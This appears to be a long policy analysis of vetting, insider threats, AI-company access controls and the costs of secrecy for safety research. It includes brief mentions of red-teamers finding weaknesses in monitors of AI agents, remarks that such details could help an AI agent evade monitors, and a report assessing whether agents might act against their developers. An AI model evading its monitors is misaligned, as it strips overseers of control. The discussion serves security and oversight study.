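The best-supported benefit of vetting is that it gives managers grounds to watch someone more closely later. The Air Force inspector general thought that Teixeira could have been put under enhanced monitoring because of what investigators had found, and that his unit might have reacted faster if it had known. Vetting helps in this way only if the findings are sent to the people who work with the employee, which reduces the employee's privacy, and if supervisors act on them.

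### The theft of the vetting files

Vetting creates its own risk because it collects the most compromising facts about trusted people in one place. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations, revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people and, in a separate theft, personnel files on 4.2 million. Some people were in both groups, so the total was about 22 million.

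The stolen material included 5.6 million people's fingerprints and completed SF-86 forms, the questionnaires that clearance applicants fill in. About 1.8 million of the victims were not applicants, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. Officials privately blamed China, which denied responsibility.

A foreign intelligence service could use such files to find people in debt or identify their relatives abroad. It could also identify spies posing as diplomats by looking for records that don't fit their cover. Officials have not publicly tied any particular recruitment to the theft, but a successful one would probably stay secret. Victims cannot change their fingerprints or personal histories as they could a bank account.

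The office's inspector general had warned for years about its weak computer security. An employer can reduce the damage from such a theft by collecting less information, deleting records once it has made a decision, and storing interview notes separately from names.

### Foreign ties and wrongful refusals

If an agency clears a spy, the whole country may suffer and the officials responsible may lose their jobs, whereas refusing a loyal applicant harms mostly the applicant, and usually nobody learns that the decision was wrong. Officials therefore have good reason to refuse doubtful cases, and the rules also require them to count doubt against the applicant.

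Foreign relatives are a common source of doubt in vetting. According to *Treason 101*, a government guide to insider spying, 39% of Americans arrested for espionage had foreign relatives, a much higher share than among cleared people in general. Having foreign relatives is therefore some evidence of risk. But suppose a fifth of four million cleared people have foreign relatives, and one cleared person in 100,000 is a spy. There would be 40 spies, about 16 of them with foreign relatives. Refusing everyone with foreign relatives would exclude 800,000 people, or about 50,000 loyal people for each spy.

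American adjudicators are supposed to weigh each foreign tie rather than refuse everyone with relatives abroad. An appeal works best when the doubt concerns a fact. Someone refused over an unpaid debt can show that they have paid it, but it is much harder to prove that a brother-in-law abroad will never ask for a favour.

The polygraph can be unfair in a similar way. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if the examiner already suspects them.

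### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. The government knew he had Communist friends when it cleared him in 1943. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme after the war, reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. By 1953 he had made enemies by opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That December the commission suspended his clearance, after a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent.

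A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it heard. The commission's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's own lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

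The case against Oppenheimer had some basis. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach from a friend on behalf of Soviet intelligence, which would trouble an adjudicator today. But the commission already knew about this in 1947. Since then, mainly the politics had changed, and his advice had become unwelcome.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team during the Second World War, had passed British vetting but gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory during the war, later lost his security clearance.

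In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules and been unfair to Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967.

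## Vetting and access limits inside AI companies

AI companies guard most of their secrets without government clearances. They limit which files, rooms and projects each employee can access, record what employees do, and check the backgrounds of some. Staff who break the rules can be fired, and those who steal secrets can go to prison, but employees don't get the published criteria or hearings that come with a clearance.

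### Closed projects and shared code

OpenAI runs its most sensitive projects under a system called "information tenting". Only people on a project's access list can see its code and data or discuss it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays Financial Times reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that staff working on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

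A tent works much like a government compartment, and OpenAI staff also describe newcomers as being "read in". But a company can admit anyone it chooses to a tent, while a compartment admits only people who already hold a Top Secret clearance.

OpenAI also added fingerprint scans for some laboratories, disconnected part of its systems from outside networks, and blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems. Press reports linked the changes to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accused of training a model on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said it was not reacting to any particular incident. Tenting would have done little to prevent such training, because anyone with a ChatGPT account can collect its answers. It protects against dishonest employees and hackers who take over an employee's account.

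Tenting also made it harder for teams to work together. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though managers later got better at admitting people to one project but not others.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people cited by NDTV. Companies like monorepos because engineers can reuse each other's work and fix a fault once for everybody. OpenAI's was so large and tangled that it may have discouraged some thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

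OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither model weights nor other critical details of its models. Even if that is true, the staff may have been right to worry, since a rival could learn a lot from what the monorepo does contain. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Will DePue, a researcher who had left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

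Logs are the usual way to catch people who misuse access they legitimately have. In most industries, a log shows who opened which file. But an employee of an AI company can ask an unreleased model for sensitive information that no file contains, so *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, recommends recording what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. Someone then has to review the logs, which the FBI failed to do with Robert Hanssen's searches, though AI may make such reviews cheaper.

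Companies have also hired people to spot spies. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that openly advertised counter-intelligence jobs are new at frontier AI companies and mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Counter-intelligence staff look for employees stealing secrets and for strangers who befriend executives to recruit or blackmail them. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security chiefs, said security teams can't veto what executives do in private.

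Model weights get the tightest protection. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people must approve access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems holding them. However, the company did not require its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, the engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files in May 2022. According to the indictment, he got material past Google's automatic checks by pasting it into a notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors said at trial that he took more than 500 files in about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

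That year a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company in China. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be at the office. Google found the uploads only at the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

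A background check in 2019 could hardly have found a plan that seems to have begun in 2022. Asking the engineer every year about outside jobs would at least have forced him to lie. Google's records were detailed enough to reconstruct the uploads once somebody looked, so reviewing them more often would probably have helped most. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so a careful professional might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

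Ding's lawyers argued that many of the files were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury wasn't persuaded, but the argument was worth trying because information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Limiting who can read a file also makes it easier to convict someone who steals it.

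The seven theft convictions still stood in December 2026, and Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Each count carried up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The recommended range was zero to six months, and the judge exceeded it with a sentence of just under a year. Sentences this short may deter thieves less than some companies expect.

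### The OpenAI engineer

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no security camera, but nearby cameras had filmed an engineer near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own models to examine the device and identify him. It fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

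Officials at first described the case as a national security matter. The engineer is a Saudi citizen, and NDTV reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. But in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government.

At a hearing on November 24, prosecutors said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His work may have given him a legitimate reason to have some of that material. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. He must wear an ankle monitor and may not contact OpenAI employees.

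The Saudi man accused of recording OpenAI meetings has pleaded not guilty to one charge of illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (EFE, *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero*, 2026). His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

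If the allegations are true, restricting access to code would not have stopped him, because a recorder picks up whatever people say in the room. Cameras and regular searches for hidden devices would have helped more. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel. An assistant that can read all of the company's documents will undermine need-to-know rules unless it shows each employee only what that employee could open directly.

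Outsiders can also exploit the access that staff have. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. Such an attack can work even if every employee is loyal, and when thousands of people can read the same store, a hacker may need to compromise only one careless employee's account.

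### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for model weights. A company reaches a level when it can probably stop attackers of a certain strength. The kind of attacker largely determines what the company has to ask of its staff, though the level doesn't set rules for them directly.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of the attack | What this implies for staff |
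|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary care with passwords |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Security training and prompt reporting of suspicious messages |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few people with access to weights, and a programme to detect insiders |
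| 4 | Routine operations by capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Checks for foreign recruitment and coercion, repeated during employment |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No reliance on any one person, however well vetted |

Employees first count as a threat at level 3. By level 5, a company has to assume that a foreign intelligence service might coach an agent for every interview, place the agent on its staff, and wait years for the agent to be promoted. Vetting can't reliably stop that, so the company also needs rules that require two people to act together. Nevo and colleagues thought that defending against the strongest states would take years and require help from the national security community.

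The SL5 Task Force, named for the fifth level, proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls in its SL5 Standard for AI Security. The Just Security article describes a similar scheme in more detail, in which vetting depends on the harm a person's access could cause.

Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or run tests involving weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a long questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. Decisions about them would be based on guidelines adapted from SEAD 4, the government's rules for granting clearances.

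Under this scheme the companies would have to classify their own jobs, and a company in a hurry has a reason to label few of them sensitive. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, deal with reluctant firms. Successful regimes had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for failure. Where one of these was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps.

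The seven regimes came about because officials or industry bodies concluded that market forces would not produce enough security. DePue's comment about speed suggests the same is true of AI. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes work better when the requirements match the risk and the firm's abilities, and when affected firms help shape them. That supports graded vetting over a single rule for everyone.

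They then compared four arrangements for AI. Standards set by law would provide the most security but burden companies the most. Security requirements could instead apply only to companies that sell to the federal government, but those companies could avoid the rules by giving up their contracts. An industry body could certify its members, though it might keep its standards low to attract them. Voluntary cooperation with the government would burden companies the least and add the least security. It could include access to government vetting, which is roughly what the United States has since offered.

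### Foreign staff and deemed exports

American export law treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, as an export to that person's country of nationality. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an employee in a California office shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, for example, that counts as an export to China.

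Licence exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until the government decides.

Companies that handle such technology usually write a technology control plan setting out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular checks that the plan works. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these plans for decades. A good plan confines the restrictions to a few jobs.

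The plans are harder to write for AI because a model may produce controlled information in answer to a question nobody has asked before, whereas an aircraft company can list its controlled drawings. Some answers might also fall under the stricter rules for military technology, under which American policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. The Just Security article suggests keeping some staff out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but letting them use the model for other work.

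In certain cases, the military rules already let an organisation consider an employee's "substantive contacts" rather than only their passport. These include regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents, or business there. A Chinese-born engineer who left as a child might present less risk than a European colleague with a consulting job in Beijing.

Nationality rules can also fail to cover the people they seem designed to restrict. Export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding is a Chinese citizen, but he became a permanent resident in 2021, so the deemed-export rule would not have restricted him when he began copying Google's files the next year. Asking about his business in China would have been more relevant.

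Such rules could affect many employees of AI companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who count as foreign persons must be smaller. Companies don't publish that share. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29% five years earlier.

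### The June 2026 export letter

A Commerce Department letter dated June 12, 2026, led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and shut out its own foreign employees. The letter went much further than the usual deemed-export rule, which covers particular technology and source code. It covered any foreign person's access to the two models, so it applied equally to a British safety researcher in San Francisco and a customer in Beijing.

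Vetting its foreign staff in advance would not have helped Anthropic, because the requirement applied to vetted and unvetted people alike. Under the ordinary procedure, a company with 500 foreign employees who needed access to a model would have to submit 500 licence applications.

The agreement that ended the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, covered only those two models. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. The government could send another such letter about a future model. An engineer choosing between job offers in San Francisco and London would have good reason to consider that.

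The Decoder relayed reports that Chinese officials had advised AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States and its allies, and that DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. These measures make it less likely that a foreign intelligence service will approach them abroad, but few American employees would accept such limits on their freedom.

### Limits from employment law

Most leading American AI companies are headquartered in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to run a background check on an applicant's or employee's character must explain the check in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

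A copy of the vetting report can be valuable to a spy. If an investigator writes that a candidate's business partner is probably an intelligence officer, a guilty candidate who reads this learns what the company knows and can warn the partner. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from making such checks at all.

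But the right to a copy also protects innocent people. The investigator may have confused the business partner with someone of the same name, which is more likely when a name has several English spellings. Only the candidate may be able to spot the mistake. An employer that investigates with its own staff avoids some of these duties, though California generally requires it to give candidates copies of the public records it gathers.

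Federal law also restricts hiring by national origin or citizenship, so rejecting everyone born in China would be illegal as well as wasteful. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described awkward boardroom conversations about suspicion of staff of Asian descent, who make up much of Silicon Valley's technical workforce. Favouring foreign workers can also be illegal. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had preferred temporary visa holders to American workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026).

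### What NSPM-11 offers

About a week before the export letter, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises with simulated attacks, better security for data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

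The memorandum doesn't explain what the vetting help would consist of. The government could search its intelligence files for an employee's contacts, which private investigators can't do. The Just Security article suggests that the government could then keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation. This might avoid the problem with California's law, since the company would have no sensitive report to hand over. The article also proposes that Congress override the state's procedural rules for a few sensitive jobs.

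The agencies had 120 days to set up the partnerships, so the deadline fell in early October 2026. In July the vetting help was still a possibility. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce their partners, so they could be vetting a company's staff without the public knowing. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a company can't demand the help and an employee can't use the memorandum to challenge a bad recommendation.

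### Government clearances for everyone

One design would require a government clearance for every employee who works on the most advanced models. The best argument for it is that a company aiming for level 4 or 5 must defend against foreign intelligence services, and the American government knows far more about them than any company does. Clearance decisions also follow published criteria, and contractors' employees can get a hearing.

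The main objection to requiring clearances is that they are normally open only to American citizens. The requirement would exclude many of the people who build and test the models, and some of them would go to work for competitors abroad. A Top Secret clearance also takes months to get. Congress would probably have to change the law too, because agencies currently sponsor people only for work that needs classified access.

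Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 800 aren't American citizens, 200 run sensitive tests, and 20 can move model weights or disable safeguards. Suppose a full investigation wrongly flags 16% of innocent people, as the polygraph set to high sensitivity did in the National Research Council's example.

| Design | Full investigations | Innocent people flagged | Shut out for lack of citizenship |
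|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for everyone | 1,200 | About 190 | 800 |
| Graded vetting | 20 | About 3 | None automatically |
| No special vetting | None | None | None |

Graded vetting would flag some more people through its lighter questions for the 200 testers. Even so, disloyal people are so rare that most of the people the first design flagged would be loyal.

### Graded vetting with government help

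Graded vetting is strictest for the few people who could do the most damage, and it lets the company keep foreign staff whose contacts raise no concern. Intelligence agencies would provide the knowledge of foreign spies that the company lacks. Nuclear reliability programmes are a precedent for checking people according to what they handle as well as what they know.

However, it could combine secret evidence with the lack of any appeal, leaving employees less protected than citizens who are refused a clearance. If the government advised a company to keep a Chinese-born engineer away from the weights without saying why, few managers would risk ignoring the advice. The engineer couldn't correct mistakes in evidence that nobody would show them. They might not even find out that the government was involved, and might think a manager preferred someone else.

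The scheme also works only if access differs by tier. If the 1,800 people in the lowest tier can all read a shared code repository containing valuable research, their vetting is too light for the harm they could do.

### No special vetting

Companies could instead vet AI staff no more than other employers vet theirs and spend the savings on access controls. These controls work regardless of an employee's motives, even when a loyal employee turns disloyal years after being hired, as many convicted insiders did. They also limit what a hacker gains from breaking into an employee's account, which vetting can't do. Lighter vetting avoids intrusive questions about relatives abroad and creates no file of employees' secrets that someone could steal.

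The administrators who run access controls can usually change their own permissions. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified NSA documents, was a systems administrator. Requiring two people to approve each change reduces the danger, but a company that has vetted neither of them is still taking a large risk with an asset that a foreign state might spend a billion dollars to steal.

This last approach is probably right for most staff, since tightly limiting their access does more good than asking about their past. The case for deeper vetting is strong for the 20 people in the example who control the weights and safeguards, and the government's help would be useful. That vetting should come with a right to challenge the result. A lawyer with a clearance, independent of both the agency and the company, could read the secret evidence, question the officials, and tell the company whether the advice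 was sound without revealing its source.

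## What secrecy costs safety research

When an AI company keeps a safety result secret, most of the people who could check it never see it. The argument for accepting that loss is sound only if the material helps attackers more than defenders, others would not soon find it, the controls on it will hold, and the harm avoided is greater than the value of the scrutiny lost.

### Who the material helps

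Instructions for growing a dangerous virus clearly help attackers more than defenders, but the balance is harder to judge for much safety research. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and had found several new weaknesses. In October two outside researchers did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. A detailed account of such weaknesses would help a dishonest employee or an AI agent trying to avoid the monitors, but it would also help every other company with similar monitors.

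Private warnings, which defenders of secrecy can propose as an alternative to publication, work for a handful of large companies but leave out universities and small firms, including whoever designs the next generation of monitors. The case for secrecy therefore holds for the details of an unfixed weakness, but much less often for the general lesson.

### How soon others would find it

A secret result is worth keeping only until others find it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, separately found weaknesses in working encryption. Some results can be repeated only with an unreleased model, which is an argument for secrecy. But that requirement shuts out academics with small budgets for longest, because a foreign government can build a comparable model or steal the result.

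The American project Venona decrypted some of the Soviet Union's wartime spy messages and helped to identify Klaus Fuchs. Soviet agents told Moscow about the project in the 1940s, but the American public did not learn of it until 1995. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997, thought that releasing the messages could have settled many of the arguments of the 1950s about who had spied. The codebreakers had a reason to stay silent, since Moscow may not have known which messages they could read, but that reason became much weaker as the messages aged.

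### Whether the controls hold

Congress created the Moynihan Commission because it suspected that the government classified too much, and the commission agreed. Officials can lose their careers for failing to classify something important but usually face no penalty for classifying something harmless. The commission argued that overclassification weakens protection for the secrets that matter, because people who see trivial documents stamped Secret stop taking the stamp seriously. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.

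The commission wanted the government to keep fewer secrets, protect them better, and have a law setting out what officials could classify. Congress never passed that law. An AI company would make the same mistake of overclassifying if it treated every internal safety report like a weapon design, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the label.

Outside reviewers also give attackers another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

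### What a few reviewers miss

The hardest premise to test in the case for secrecy is that it prevents more harm than the lost scrutiny causes, because nobody can count the errors outsiders would have found. Companies and governments usually reply that a few trusted reviewers can check the work. Hypothetically, each reviewer might have a 10% chance of spotting a particular error and a 1% chance per year of leaking the material.

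| Reviewers | Chance that somebody spots the error | Chance that the secret lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |

Going from three reviewers to 20 more than triples the chance of finding the error but lowers the chance of keeping the secret by 15 percentage points. The real gain would be smaller, since reviewers with similar training overlook similar things. Whether it justifies the added risk depends on the harm a leak would do. Three reviewers may be too many for instructions for making a virus, while 20 seems well worth the risk for a company's argument that its model is safe.

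Chosen reviewers also tend to check only what they are asked to check. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with a warrant listen in. The encryption method was classified, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no significant weakness. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T without access to the classified design, found a flaw in a different part of the system. A 16-bit checksum protected the data that let officials listen, so someone could defeat the government's access by trying about 65,000 values, usually in less than an hour. The experts had done their job properly, but their first review covered only the encryption method.

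### The case for openness

Outsiders have caught errors in AI companies' safety arguments too. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of a section of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating AI research, and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its model was used, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR was criticising the reasoning, so the conclusion may still be correct, but without the review readers would have had only Anthropic's word that the reasoning was sound.

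Openness also lets safety methods spread to rivals. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Companies now use descendants of this method to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. The method also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell, so anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast will consider its spread a mixed success.

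Secrecy can also weaken accountability. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. In that version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

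Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But it was more reassuring than the private version, and only someone who had read both could point this out.

### Ten alignment papers

Safety claims also go unchecked for reasons other than secrecy. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of checking in published papers on alignment, the problem of making capable AI systems behave acceptably even in the worst conditions. Navaie argues that this field needs stricter standards than the rest of AI research. Ordinary AI papers show that a system can do something, but safety papers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary pushes it.

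Navaie coded ten papers in a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met the standard for transparency. Four reported results for worst-case or adversarial conditions.

Navaie found no citation of an independent check in ten alignment papers, but that is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 27.8%. Even if one alignment paper in five cited an independent check, a sample of ten would contain none about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Navaie coded every paper alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The full study will cover at least 30 papers with two coders. If it also found none in 30, the upper limit of the interval would fall to about 11%.

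The measure probably also undercounts outside checks, because a replication usually comes out after the paper it tests, so the original paper can't cite it. The pilot is better evidence that authors rarely arrange a check before publishing than that nobody ever checks their work. Since these papers are public, any lack of outside verification must be partly due to money and careers. Researchers get little credit for repeating somebody else's experiment, and publishing more would not change that.

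### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at a frontier company so far. From August 12 to October 29, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's training and computing data, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

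An outsider was useful here partly because it discounted unreliable evidence. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because one person's speed is different from the whole company's.

Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledged that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence.

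Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he thought revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

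If AI is improving dangerously fast, McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide particular methods. It is a weaker reason to hide evidence that shows only how fast the company is moving, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material was of that kind. The commercial reason would have led to the same redactions even without any danger.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes, relied on much less hidden evidence. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because the causes of a research speed-up are more useful to a rival than a description of how agents might misbehave.

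METR's conclusions also required more judgment than a measurement would, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold. A second team with the same access could test such judgments without publishing anything. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission for access. A company that disliked one reviewer's findings could choose a reviewer more likely to agree with it next time.

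### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

The government's testing is even harder to check. Under President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026), the NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark and threshold for hacking ability. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

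The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, though there are good ones. Published test questions would show a foreign government which attacks American experts consider most serious. A developer that knew the threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it.

Those reasons apply less well to the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies give the government early access to their models. The order calls the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. Officials shared the framework's details with participating companies but still had not published it in September, and the White House did not answer when CBS News asked about this. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the public can't judge the benchmarks or see who helped shape the framework.

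Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and who could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The practice it describes goes beyond the order, which states that it authorises no licensing requirement. But readers can't check how closely practice follows the order while the framework is secret.

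The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the government said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and was withholding all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited three exemptions for it, which cover classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within or between agencies.

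The last exemption is a surprising choice for a finished policy. Courts let agencies withhold the discussions that lead to a decision, so that officials can speak frankly, but generally not the decision itself. The other two exemptions may be stronger, but a judge could still find that some of the seven pages are safe to release. For example, a page explaining how a company volunteers would not help a hacker.

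The Federation of American Scientists, which studies science policy, suggests a middle course in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the technical assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. The government would also publish its criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Because the centres depend on government money, they would be better at catching technical errors than at exposing political ones.

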